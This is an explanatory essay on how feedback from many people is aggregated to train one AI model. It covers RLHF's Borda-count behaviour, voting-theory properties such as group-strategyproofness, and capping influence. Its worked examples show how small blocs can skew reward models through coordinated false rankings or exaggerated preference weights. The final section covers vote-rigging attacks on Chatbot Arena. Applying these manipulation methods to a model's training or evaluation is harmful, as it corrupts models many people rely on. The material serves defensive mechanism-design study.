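# Collusion resistance when many people's feedback trains one AI model

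## How feedback from many people becomes one model

Developers train many AI models using feedback from large numbers of people. They pay workers to compare a chatbot's answers, collect users' ratings, or ask members of the public how the chatbot should behave, and they combine this feedback to train a single model that everyone uses. Collusion resistance means that a group acting together cannot gain more influence over that model than it should have.

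A shared model is one AI model whose behaviour developers set by combining input from many contributors. A contributor is anyone whose labels, ratings, principles or model updates enter the training. An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns contributions into one result. A bloc is a set of contributors who coordinate what they submit, or whose submissions move together for some other reason. Much of the theory comes from the study of voting. Under certain idealised assumptions, the standard way of training on human preferences picks the same winner as an eighteenth-century voting rule.

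### Where contributions enter

Feedback enters mainly through preference labels, for which a person compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Lambert reports in *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter on this kind of training, that professional workforces produce the datasets behind the most popular language models. A data vendor organises the workers, agrees detailed instructions with the developer and delivers labels in weekly batches, and a smaller contract costs about $500,000. The developer combines the labels and, as Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, also decides who qualifies as a labeller, how to word the question, and whether to drop a labeller whose answers are too often unexpected.

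Users of finished products also give feedback. ChatGPT has at times shown people two responses and asked which they prefer, many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures and record which one the user picks. The company running the product combines these votes. Some companies train on them and others only use them to compare models, and outsiders usually cannot tell which. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all of its human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it.

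In a third method, constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a language model uses them to compare answers. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), a feedback model receives a prompt, some of the principles and two answers marked A and B, and the probability it assigns to each letter becomes a training example. One sentence in the list can therefore influence a great many comparisons, which makes it valuable to help write the list.

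Companies differ in how much of that authorship they share. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its Claude models itself and consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers, including a California judge and a Vatican official, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) set out a process for drawing the principles from public input instead. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) used public input but left the final decisions to the company. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four candidate answers to between 5 and 20 prompts. Researchers, partly using a reasoning model, turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting the rest aside.

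The fourth kind of contribution is a model update. In federated learning, each participant (a phone, say, or a hospital) trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's weights. The operator of the central server averages these changes, often counting those from participants with more data more heavily, and sends out the new version. The operator never sees the data behind an update, so it has less evidence for judging one that looks odd.

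Small choices in an aggregation rule can change how much influence each participant has. For *CoVal*, a dataset from the same OpenAI survey, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate criteria for a good answer from −10 to +10 and let them add their own. In the fuller version of the dataset, each criterion counts for its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Only the person who adds a criterion rates it. Someone who adds a criterion and rates it 10 therefore contributes as much to the score as sixteen people who rate another criterion 5 on average, since the fourth root of sixteen is two. This has little effect at present because OpenAI offers CoVal as a tool for diagnosing models, but it would matter a good deal if a training pipeline used the same rule.

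### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's preference labels to change how a model behaves. It starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The developer has this model produce pairs of answers to a large set of prompts, and people mark which answer in each pair they prefer. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training.

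Next the developer fits a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The fitting relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model from 1952 that links scores to the outcomes of comparisons. If answer A has reward r(A) and answer B has reward r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a probability of one half of being preferred, and if one answer's reward is higher by 1, its probability is about 73%. The developer adjusts the network until these probabilities match the recorded labels as closely as possible. In the last step, the developer trains the original model by reinforcement learning. The original model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Machine-learning researchers call the trained model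 the policy.

The formula assumes one underlying set of rewards and treats disagreement as noise around it. But real labellers disagree because they want different things. The reward model cannot represent this because its input is the prompt and the answer, not the identity of the person who judged them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context and examines what the fitting procedure does with it. For collusion, this means the fit is the same whether twenty people agreed beforehand what to submit or reached the same view separately.

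### Why the fitted rewards follow a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the procedure ranks the answers by Borda count. Under that voting rule, each voter ranks all the options, an option earns one point for every option ranked below it, and the highest total wins. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that needs little beyond school calculus.

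Suppose that people compare every pair of answers equally often. When the rewards fit the comparisons best, no small change to any one reward improves the fit, so each answer's predicted win probabilities against all rivals add up to the win shares that people actually gave it. If r(A) is greater than r(B), the formula gives A a better chance than B against any third answer, and a better than even chance against B itself. A's predicted total is therefore larger than B's, and so is its actual total. Conversely, an answer with a larger actual total must have a larger reward. The actual total is the Borda count, because a person with a full ranking gives an answer one pairwise win for each answer placed below it.

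In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options. Four voters rank them A > B > C, four A > C > B, nine B > C > A, four C > A > B, and two C > B > A. The last column below gives the rewards that a Bradley-Terry fit to these rankings would produce, with the rewards set to sum to zero.

| Answer | First choices | Pairwise wins | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
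| A | 8 | 12 over B, 8 over C | 20 | −0.175 |
| B | 9 | 11 over A, 13 over C | 24 | 0.058 |
| C | 6 | 15 over A, 10 over B | 25 | 0.117 |

C wins with the fewest first choices, even though 13 of the 23 people prefer B to C. It wins by one point, and two of B's nine supporters could reverse the result by falsely ranking C last.

The equivalence describes an idealised pipeline. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward function that can take any shape. Kim and colleagues assume that every person has a strict and complete ranking. In practice, the most important assumption is that pairs are sampled evenly. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), which restates the theorem for leaderboards that rank chatbots by user votes, warns that the result may fail when some pairs are compared more often than others. Developers do not sample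 evenly from all possible answers. Lambert describes a strong preference for labels on the current model's own outputs, so the comparisons concentrate on the kinds of answers it already tends to write.

Pre-processing can change the rule too. Coyne notes that when several labellers judge the same pair, a developer can train the reward model on either the majority verdict or the percentage favouring each answer. The Borda result still holds with percentages, but with majority verdicts the 23 voters above produce a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), and the fitted model gives all three answers the same reward. I would therefore read the theorem as the best available account of what the textbook procedure does when people disagree, not as a description of any particular company's system. It also explains why results about voting apply to reward models.

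### The near-tie

Kim and colleagues use the simplest case, a choice between two answers, to show what happens after the reward model is fitted. Slightly more than half the contributors prefer answer 1, and the rest prefer answer 2. The fitted rewards are close too, differing by about 0.004 when 501 people prefer answer 1 and 499 prefer answer 2. But a policy trained purely to maximise reward gives answer 1 every time, because answer 1 scores higher, however small the gap. If two of the 501 preferred answer 2 instead, the policy would give answer 2 every time.

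With more answers to choose from, the winning group can be much smaller. In a second construction by Kim and colleagues, the contributors divide almost equally into groups, one for each answer. Each group favours its own answer and splits evenly over the others. One group is slightly larger than average, and another is smaller by the same amount. Reward maximisation puts all the probability on the largest group's favourite. With ten answers, that group is barely more than 10% of the pool.

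Both results concern RLHF without regularisation, but most developers add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. This penalty makes the jump more gradual. At the optimum, the odds of answer 1 over answer 2 equal the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(reward gap/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model is indifferent between the two answers and β is 0.1, the 501 to 499 split yields answer 1 about 51% of the time. A 55 to 45 split yields it 88% of the time, and the reverse split 12%, so a shift of ten percentage points in opinion changes how often the model gives answer 1 by 76 points. A weaker penalty makes the model even more sensitive to the split, and the abrupt jump returns if the developer configures the finished model always to output its most probable answer.

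This gives a small group a reason to organise. One person acting alone will rarely decide a question, because few are close enough to turn on a single judgement. Twenty people who submit the same preference decide every two-answer question on which the rest of the pool is split by fewer than twenty. In a pool of 1,000, their population share (the fraction of all contributors they make up) is 2%, but the questions they decide affect how the shared model answers everyone. The pool for any one question may also be far smaller than the total number of participants. In CoVal, about 1,000 people took part, but an average of 16.7 contributed to each prompt's criteria.

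People can skew a model's training without meaning any harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users say they would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Low-income students then lose information they badly need, while the majority gains only a little convenience. A pairwise vote doesn't record how much is at stake for the voter, so the low-income students can only make up for this with numbers or coordination.

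How easily a group can skew the model depends on how its feedback enters training. Paid labellers judge pairs of answers that the developer assigns, under instructions and checks that the developer also controls. A group of users can write its own prompts and agree on which answers to reward, so ordinary product feedback looks like the easier target, provided that the company trains on it.

Some of this changes if communities train separate models instead of sharing one. Groups that disagree no longer have to compete over a single default, and a bloc gains nothing from outvoting people whose model it does not use. OpenAI has raised the milder idea of offering several sets of defaults that reflect different perspectives. But each community still has to aggregate its own members' feedback, and its smaller pool gives an organised group more weight. Fifty people are 0.5% of a pool of 10,000 but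 10% of a community of 500. Someone also has to decide who belongs to each community, because fewer outsiders are needed to capture its model by joining just to vote. And if the communities build on a common base model or accept common limits on what their models may do, groups can still compete to control what is shared.

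## What collusion resistance means and what it is often confused with

The definition of collusion resistance above refers to the influence a group should have, but does not specify how much that is or how to measure it. People who use the term disagree mainly about how much. Some hold that a group should gain nothing by coordinating, so that its members do no better than if each reported honestly. Others accept that groups will coordinate and want to cap the resulting influence.

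Anyone who claims that a rule resists collusion also has to say what the colluders can do. Five friends who coordinate their labels are a weaker opponent than a company that can pay hundreds of people or open fake accounts. Voting theorists and statisticians have defined several related properties, each for a particular kind of opponent, that are easy to mistake for collusion resistance.

### Lying alone and lying together

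A rule is strategyproof if no single contributor can get a result they prefer by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to labellers. In the paper's setup, each labeller has a personal reward function and judges a fixed set of answer pairs. An honest labeller chooses according to that function, with the randomness that the Bradley-Terry formula implies. A strategic labeller chooses as if they had a different function, selected to steer the trained model. The training method is strategyproof if honesty gives every labeller at least as good a model, on average, as pretending would, whatever labels the others submit. A looser version, ε-strategyproofness, lets a labeller gain up to ε by pretending.

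Strategyproofness limits what one person who cares about the result can gain by lying. Whether RLHF is strategyproof depends partly on what labellers can distort. It is not strategyproof if they can exaggerate how consistently they favour one answer over another. But *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that, in its model, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule when choices contain no randomness and a labeller can only change which answer to pick.

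A strategyproof rule may still let two people gain by misreporting together. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti observe in *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) that many rules pass tests for individual manipulation only because one voter has so little influence. In the 23-voter example above, B's supporters need two false ballots to win, because one produces only a tie.

A rule is group-strategyproof if no coalition can manipulate it. In the version that Arribillaga and colleagues use, a coalition manipulates the rule only if every member prefers the new result. *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability* (2023) argues that this requirement leaves no doubt about why each member would take part. Many theorists call this version the weak form. The strong form, which *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) describes, also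 rules out joint lies that benefit some members and leave the others no worse off.

The weak and strong forms are equivalent if nobody is ever indifferent between two results, because any change leaves each member either better or worse off. But contributors to a shared model are surely indifferent to much of what it does. Suppose a labeller wants a chatbot to recommend her brother's software, and four colleagues with no opinion choose that answer as a favour to her. Only the strong form forbids this. If a colleague slightly dislikes the answer but accepts $50 to choose it, even the strong form does not forbid the deal, because it ignores the payment.

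*Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains* (2015) calls a mechanism collusion-proof if no coalition can raise its members' total utility by misreporting jointly. The definition uses total utility because members who gain could pay those who lose. Theorists often relax this demanding standard by limiting the coalition's size. For example, *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) designs payments to encourage honest ratings. For more than 95% of its randomly generated problems, it found a payment scheme that could withstand coalitions of up to half the raters.

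On some questions, if no individual can gain by lying, no group can either. Arribillaga and colleagues give the example of single-peaked preferences, where the options lie on a line and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. How cautious a chatbot should be might be such a question. *The structure of two-valued strategy-proof social choice functions with indifference* (2020) notes that the same is true of choices between two options when the number of voters is finite. In a majority vote between two answers, a false vote can only help the answer the voter likes less, so no group gains by lying.

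Yet a bloc with 51% of the votes wins every such question by voting honestly. A dictatorship is also group-strategyproof, because any coalition that changes the result must include the dictator, who already has her favourite and so has nothing to gain. A developer could therefore satisfy the definition by training on one labeller's judgements and discarding everyone else's. Group-strategyproofness limits what a group can gain by lying, but a group can have a lot of influence while reporting honestly.

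Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, compare the gain from lying with the gain from turning out more people. They count how many extra honest copies of a voter's ballot it would take, in the worst case, to help her as much as her best lie would. Under the Borda count, that number is the number of options minus two, however many people vote. With five options and 1,001 voters, it takes three copies under the Borda count and 500 under plurality voting, where the option with the most first choices wins.

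Condorcet-consistent rules choose any option that beats every other one head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends them as less manipulable than Borda-like averaging, but by Berker and colleagues' measure they are much more manipulable, since a lie can be worth at least 500 honest votes in the same electorate. However, Arribillaga and colleagues show that these rules allow no "obvious" manipulation by any coalition smaller than half the electorate, meaning one whose advantage the coalition can recognise without knowing how outsiders will vote. Anyone who calls a rule hard to manipulate therefore needs to say what kind of manipulation they mean.

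Lying can also get a group results that no amount of honest turnout would. Berker and colleagues construct an example for Copeland's method, which gives an option a point for each rival it beats and half a point for each tie. Two voters disagree about every pair of the five leading options except one pair. If honest voters with the same rankings as these two join in equal numbers, their ballots cancel out on every other pair and the winner never changes. But if the two voters both rank their compromise option first, it wins, and both prefer it to the original winner. The result depends on adding equal numbers of copies of each voter, and might not hold if the numbers differed.

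### Extra accounts and corrupted data

Voting theorists call a rule false-name-proof if one person cannot gain by voting several times under different names. In the strong version, which *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) describes, the extra votes may differ. Strong false-name-proofness implies strategyproofness, but it is hard to achieve. In one setting where voters choose a set of objects, the only rules that are false-name-proof, strategyproof and able to produce every outcome are those that select each object either whenever at least one person votes for it or only when everyone does. Duplicate votes don't change the result under either threshold, but neither threshold is much use for weighing opinion in a large pool. *Safe Voting* (2020) notes that research on such rules has mainly produced impossibility results, and mentions the alternative of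 finding and removing Sybils, which are duplicate accounts run by one person.

Removing duplicate accounts doesn't stop real people from acting together. In his essay collection *Proof of Stake*, Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, compares an attacker who controls ten thousand fake accounts with one who pays ten thousand real users a cent each. Both can take the same amount of money from a fund that rewards popular projects, but a perfect identity check stops only the attacker with fake accounts.

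Machine-learning researchers usually start from the data rather than the people who provide it. Kleine Buening and colleagues contrast their own work with robustness research, which assumes that an adversary has manipulated some fraction ε of the training samples. In some versions the adversary can only reverse preferences, and in others it can also alter the material being judged. The aim is to limit how much worse the trained model becomes for a given ε, regardless of what the adversary wants or how many people corrupted the samples.

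This generality is attractive, but the guarantee applies to samples rather than people. If 20 of 1,000 contributors each submit five times as many labels as everyone else, they make up 2% of the pool and supply about 9% of the data. Average damage can also stay within the limit while the model's behavior on a narrow topic is completely reversed, which may be all that a bloc wants. The analysis also assumes that the corrupted dataset is an altered version of a clean one. When members of a group agree and label honestly, their labels are part of the clean data, so the guarantee doesn't limit their influence.

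### Removing the gain or capping the influence

A rule removes the gain from coordination if a group's members get no more by acting together than they would by reporting honestly and separately. Group-strategyproofness and collusion-proofness with side payments are both versions of this goal. Its main attraction is that it doesn't penalize sincere people for agreeing. If a hundred people would have given the same honest labels without ever meeting, they have gained nothing from coordination, so this goal doesn't require reducing their weight.

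Buterin's essay *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020) explains why the goal cannot be achieved in many situations. Suppose three people share a prize that any two of them can seize. If they start with a third each, A and B can exclude C and take half each. C can then offer A two-thirds and keep a third, which is better for both. B, who now has nothing, can offer C two-thirds and keep a third. Some pair can always improve on the current division. Game theorists call this a majority game, and the same instability arises in larger groups when any majority can take everything. Some conflicts over a chatbot don't have this instability. If 60% of contributors prefer one of two answers, any coalition able to change the result must include some of them, and they would be worse off. The instability could return if contributors bargained over many questions at once or paid one another for votes, because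 a majority could then divide the gains in many ways.

*Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (Miller, Weyl and Erichsen, 2023) takes the other approach, capping influence instead of trying to remove the gain from collusion. In quadratic funding, a sponsor adds money to donations for public projects so that each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If one person gives $100, the project receives $100 and the sponsor adds nothing. If a hundred people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. Many small donations attract more money because they are taken as a sign that a project benefits many people. A club can exploit this by dividing its money among its members before they donate.

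Fake accounts can exploit the formula too, but Miller and colleagues argue that stopping them solves only a small part of the problem. The proof that quadratic funding is optimal assumes isolated, self-interested donors, and ordinary friends and colleagues violate that assumption without planning anything. By Miller and colleagues' criterion, people should not gain disproportionate power from existing relationships. A group that can coordinate should get diminishing returns, as a single donor does. They formalize this in three conditions. A project should also receive more when its supporters are diverse than when they are all alike.

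The fundraising platform Gitcoin used ordinary quadratic funding from 2018 to 2023. In *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) attribute its problems there to the assumption that donors are isolated and selfish. Gitcoin then adopted a version that accounts for connections between donors, which has directed $2.9 million to projects, according to Miller's *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design*. Miller proposes the same approach for decisions about AI alignment, but Gitcoin used it to distribute money, so its record cannot show whether the approach would work for training a model.

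A cap can also depend on headcount alone, as in population-bounded manipulability, which ties the limit to a group's share of the population. The operator can apply a headcount cap to every possible group at once without knowing who is connected to whom, whereas a discount for existing relationships requires that information.

### Five test cases

The table shows whether each property would limit what the group gains in particular cases. The last column refers to a cap like the one Miller, Weyl and Erichsen propose.

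| Case | Strategyproof | Group-strategyproof | Sybil-resistant | Robust to a corrupted fraction | Cap on connected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person with ten accounts | No | No | Yes | Up to the assumed fraction | If the operator links the accounts |
| Ten people paid to vote alike | No | Strong form only, if the sellers are indifferent | No | Up to the assumed fraction | If the operator knows of the link |
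| Advocacy group that labels honestly | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Minority that organises to be heard | No | Only against joint lies | No | No | Yes |
| Majority that shuts out a minority | No | Only against joint lies | No | No | If its members are connected |

One person with ten accounts can gain influence without lying, by marking the answer she really prefers ten times. Strategyproofness and group-strategyproofness both take the list of contributors as given, so neither limits her. Removing the gain from coordination helps only if that gain is measured against what she could do from one account. A headcount cap allows her ten people's influence unless someone removes the duplicate accounts first.

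People who sell their votes can be real and pass any identity check. *Coordination, Good and Bad* explains why their votes are cheap: each seller receives the whole bribe but bears only a small part of the harm. Suppose a change to the model would cost each of 1,000 people $10, and ten votes are enough to bring it about. A buyer can pay ten sellers $11 each, or $110 in total, and each seller comes out a dollar ahead even after bearing their share of the $10,000 loss. Ordinary group-strategyproofness doesn't cover this because the sellers want the money, not the result. A rule that rewards diverse support could make things worse, because if the buyer recruits ten strangers from different backgrounds, their agreement looks like the support the rule is meant to favour.

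The advocacy group shows the difference between resisting collusion and capping influence most clearly. Suppose 1,000 people choose between two answers, and the 980 outside the group split 485 to 495. The group's 20 members honestly vote for the less popular answer, which now wins 505 to 495. They would have voted the same way even if they had been strangers, so coordination gained them nothing. Someone who wants to cap influence might object that 2% of the pool reversed the result, but the other 485 people on the winning side were just as necessary. Singling out the 20 assumes that their agreement is worth less because they know each other. That is reasonable if they copied their opinions from a newsletter, but much less so if they are nurses who reached the same view through long experience.

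The low-income students in the earlier example are a minority that might organise to get a college-admissions chatbot to mention the Pell Grant. If they persuade more students to take part and everyone labels honestly, they change only who participates. Berker and colleagues give a similar example of an honest alternative to manipulation, in which a voter drives like-minded neighbours to the polls. If the students also agree to mark down strong rival answers that they actually like, they are misreporting together, and a group-strategyproof rule would prevent them from gaining by it. A headcount cap would still let them organise up to their share of the pool. A discount for people who know each other could give them less influence than the same number of students who had never met, even though they organised to overcome a majority that hardly noticed their needs.

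A majority can shut out a minority without anyone lying. If 600 of 1,000 contributors honestly dislike every answer that the other 400 favour, majority voting gives the 600 every decision. The 600 may also trade votes across questions, each voting against a few answers they like in return for support on other questions. A definition that applies to one question at a time can miss this trade, because some members lose on each question but gain overall. Robustness to corrupted data does not help either, because it usually depends on most of the data being good.

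A headcount cap addresses the majority's power, since 60% of the people currently have 100% of the influence. However, a model that gives a single answer to a question cannot split it 60/40, so the developer would have to let the model vary its answers or let the minority prevail on some questions.

### Telling collusion from legitimate organising

The paid voters and the honest advocates might submit exactly the same labels. In *Coordination, Good and Bad*, Buterin argues that this is a general problem. Applied to aggregation rules, his argument has these steps:

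1. People's actions result from their own knowledge, goals and preferences together with the incentives that others give them.
2. Different combinations of these can lead to the same action, so people who collude often act just as they might have acted independently.
3. An aggregation rule has only people's actions to work with.
4. No rule can therefore reliably separate harmful collusion from legitimate agreement on the basis of what people submit.
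5. A rule strict enough to stop all harmful collusion will also penalise some people who have done nothing wrong.

Buterin illustrates the overlap with three sellers. Acting independently, they might charge between $5 and $10 for a product, depending on their costs. If they collude, they might charge between $8 and $13, so a price of $8.75 is consistent with either. A law against charging more than $8 would punish honest sellers with high costs, while a law against collusion, if enforceable, would let them charge what they need to. He concludes that one should judge intentions instead of actions, and design institutions that make large-scale collusion difficult.

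One objection to the third step is that real operators can see more than a single action. They have timing, account histories and patterns across many questions, so they can notice when a thousand prices rise on the same morning or a hundred accounts suddenly change how they label one topic. This is a good reason to doubt the third step as it applies to them. But such patterns don't show why people acted together, and members of an honest campaign may all be responding to the same email. To establish that someone paid or threatened the participants, an investigator usually needs messages, bank records or a witness, and Buterin himself points to the rewards that antitrust authorities offer whistleblowers. A company that hires its labellers through a vendor has some chance of obtaining such evidence, while one that collects anonymous thumbs-up votes has very little.

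Miller and colleagues accept that good and bad coordination look alike, and say there is no mathematical difference between them. But they conclude that the designer should stop trying to tell them apart and should give less weight to agreement among connected people in every case. The designer then doesn't have to guess anyone's motives, but honest groups lose influence because their members know each other. The harm is greatest when shared experience brought the members together. For example, patients who meet at a clinic may agree about medical advice because they all know something that other contributors don't.

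A secret ballot can also obstruct vote buying without identifying which votes were bought. A voter cannot prove to a buyer how she voted, so the buyer has less reason to pay. Honest advocates lose nothing, because they never needed to prove their votes. Even if Buterin's fourth step is true, then, a designer can still make bribery harder. But secrecy does not stop collusion among people who trust one another, and it has no effect on a majority whose members sincerely want to exclude someone.

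The hardest problem is defining harmful collusion. Buterin uses the word "collusion" for undesired coordination, and his examples include vote selling, price fixing and soldiers who sacrifice themselves for an aggressor state. In each, a group cooperates at the expense of people outside it, and he judges that the world as a whole is worse off. Most political organising also comes at somebody's expense, so whether coordination counts as harmful depends mostly on that judgement about the world as a whole. When the students get the Pell Grant mentioned, other users have to read a sentence they didn't want, but few people would call that harmful. The developer of a shared model usually decides which coordination is undesired, and may have a stake in the answer. If users organised to make a chatbot more candid about its maker's failings, the maker would have a motive to call it collusion.

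## How a coordinated minority can steer the result

A group far smaller than a majority can change how a shared model behaves. Its members can rank a strong rival falsely low, exaggerate how much they care about something that other contributors ignore, vote from extra accounts, or concentrate their ratings on the questions that matter most to them, which they can do honestly. The evidence for these tactics includes simple arithmetic and experiments on trained models, but very little of it comes from attacks on products that people use.

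### Eleven evaluators out of a hundred

Suppose 100 evaluators rank three answers. Fifty-five rank them A, B, C and the other 45 rank them B, A, C, so everyone puts C last. Under the Borda count, an answer gets two points for each first place and one for each second place, so A wins with 155 points to B's 145.

Now 11 of the 45 agree to report B, C, A. They still put B first, so B keeps its 145 points. A loses a point from each of them and falls to 144, so B wins. One of them acting alone would only have brought A down to 154, and ten would have produced a tie. All 11 prefer B to A, so every member of the group gains, which violates even the weak form of group-strategyproofness.

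Labellers in RLHF compare pairs instead of submitting rankings, so the equivalent lie is to mark C above A whenever the two appear together. Because the standard method of fitting a reward model ranks answers by Borda count, the lie also affects the trained model. The last row of the table gives the result for a policy with a drift penalty of β = 0.1 and a starting model with no preference among the answers.

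| | Everyone honest | 11 rank A last | All 45 rank A last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count of A | 155 | 144 | 110 |
| Borda count of B | 145 | 145 | 145 |
| Borda count of C | 0 | 11 | 45 |
| A against B, head to head | 55 to 45 | 55 to 45 | 55 to 45 |
| A against C, head to head | 100 to 0 | 89 to 11 | 55 to 45 |
| How often the model gives A | 88% | 45% | 0.5% |

With 11 liars, B's fitted reward is about 0.02 higher than A's, so the penalised policy gives the two answers almost equally often. A policy trained purely to maximise reward would switch from always giving A to always giving B. If all 45 lie, even the penalised policy almost never gives A, although 55 of the 100 evaluators prefer it.

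A still wins under pairwise majority. It beats B 55 to 45 whatever the minority claims about C, and it beats C in every column. A is safe here because more than half of the evaluators rank it first. When no answer has that much support, false rankings can change the winner under majority rules too.

The majority could also have defended itself under the Borda count. If two of the 55 had ranked C above B, B would have dropped to 143 and A would have won by a point. But those two voters would have had to know about the plan and agree to lie in return. Much of the minority's advantage comes from being better organised than the majority.

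A developer who checks for unusual labels may notice the lie in this example, because 89 people say that A is better than C and only 11 disagree. Such checks work less well if C is a reasonable answer that some honest people prefer. The lie also requires that people be asked to compare A with C. If the developer only asks them to compare A with B, the 45 can do no better than vote honestly.

### One labeller who exaggerates

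When a rule adds up how strongly people feel, contributors can gain by overstating their feelings. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of online ratings, where a user may leave an extreme score to pull the average towards their own view.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that labellers can steer the result of an existing RLHF method called Pessimistic Social Welfare. The method estimates a separate reward function for each labeller, adds them together and chooses the policy with the highest total, using cautious estimates where data is scarce. Their simplest example has two labellers and two features of an answer. Suppose Ann cares only about humour and Ben only about detail. Answer 1 scores ½ on both features, while answer 2 scores ¾ on humour and 0 on detail. If both labellers are honest,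 answer 1 wins with a total of 1 against ¾.

Ann can do better by pretending to dislike detail as much as she likes humour. Answer 1 then appears to be worth nothing to her, so its total falls to ½ and answer 2 wins. Her actual benefit rises from ½ to ¾, and Ben's falls from ½ to 0.

A rule designed to protect the worst-off labeller can be manipulated with the same lie. MaxMin-RLHF chooses the policy that makes the least satisfied labeller as satisfied as possible. Suppose Ben now gives humour and detail equal weight. Answer 1 is truly worth ½ to both Ann and Ben, and answer 2 is worth ¾ to Ann but only ⅜ to Ben, so the method should choose answer 1. If Ann claims that answer 1 is worth nothing to her, she appears to be the worst-off labeller under that answer, and the method switches to answer 2.

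Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeller can make the policy from Pessimistic Social Welfare almost arbitrarily bad. In a version of their construction with invented details, ten labellers care mildly about accuracy, with a weight of 0.1 each. An eleventh cares only about praise for a particular company, and nobody cares about bullet points. There are two possible answers. One is almost perfectly accurate, with no praise and no bullet points. The other is completely inaccurate, contains a trace of praise (0.01 on a scale where 1 is high) and is full of bullet points.

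By the labellers' true preferences, the accurate answer has a total value of almost 1 and the other answer has 0.01. Exaggerating her love of praise would not help the eleventh labeller much, because the second answer contains so little of it. Instead, she claims to care only about bullet points and gives them the maximum weight of 1, which equals the combined weight of the other ten labellers. The second answer scores slightly higher on bullet points than the first does on accuracy, so it narrowly wins. The group loses about 99% of the possible value, and the labeller gains 0.01. Reducing the amount of praise in the second answer can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 100%.

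This worst case depends on several assumptions. Each labeller's reward function is linear, meaning it is a weighted sum of known features, and the method has unlimited data from every labeller. One feature sharply separates the two answers, though nobody cares about it. The honest labellers' weights are also far below the permitted maximum. If each of the ten honest labellers gave accuracy a weight of 1, they would outweigh the eleventh by ten to one and her lie would fail.

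A group can control the outcome under less favourable conditions than one person would need. If honest labellers typically use a quarter of the maximum weight, a bloc that makes up just over a fifth of the pool can outweigh everyone else by reporting the maximum. The result is therefore a reason to worry about rules that weight feedback by people's reported intensity, but it is weaker evidence of how often a lone labeller could wreck a real model.

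Labellers who only choose between two answers can still exaggerate by choosing more consistently than their preferences justify. In the example above, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that each of the ten honest labellers picks the accurate answer about 52.5% of the time, because they only slightly prefer it. If the eleventh picks the other answer every time, that answer receives about 52% of all the choices. A single reward model trained on the pooled labels would then favour it too.

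### Votes on chatbot leaderboards

Researchers have studied vote rigging most closely on Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor submits a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The votes rank finished models and do not train them. The site is still a useful guide to how many votes it takes to influence an open pool, because the public can vote and the site fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, much as a developer does with preference labels.

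Huang and colleagues, in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), simulated an attacker who wants to promote or demote one model. The leaderboard hides which model wrote each answer, but the researchers could recognise a chosen model's answers from simple patterns in the wording, with more than 95% accuracy for most models. The simulated attacker votes only when that model appears.

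Researchers used a record of about 1.7 million real votes to estimate that moving one of the top five models by one place would take between 163 and 3,125 votes. Moving the second-placed model to first would take 696 votes, or about 0.04% of the total. Models near the bottom had fewer votes, and moving one of them by one place would take between 126 and 259.

An attacker has to submit many prompts for each vote, because the right model doesn't appear every time. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes but 206,000 prompts. If the site limited each account to 100 prompts a day, an attacker with 69 accounts, or a company with 69 willing employees, could submit that many in a month without exceeding the limit. Huang and colleagues concede that a well-funded attacker could hire many people to cast legitimate-looking votes and avoid detection.

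*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can promote a model by voting on pairs that don't include it. With more than 190 models on the site, any given model appears in only about 1% of comparisons, so an attacker who votes only on those wastes most prompts. Votes on other pairs also help because all the Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another. If model X has often lost to the attacker's favourite and now starts to beat other models, X's score rises, and the favourite's past wins over X count for more.

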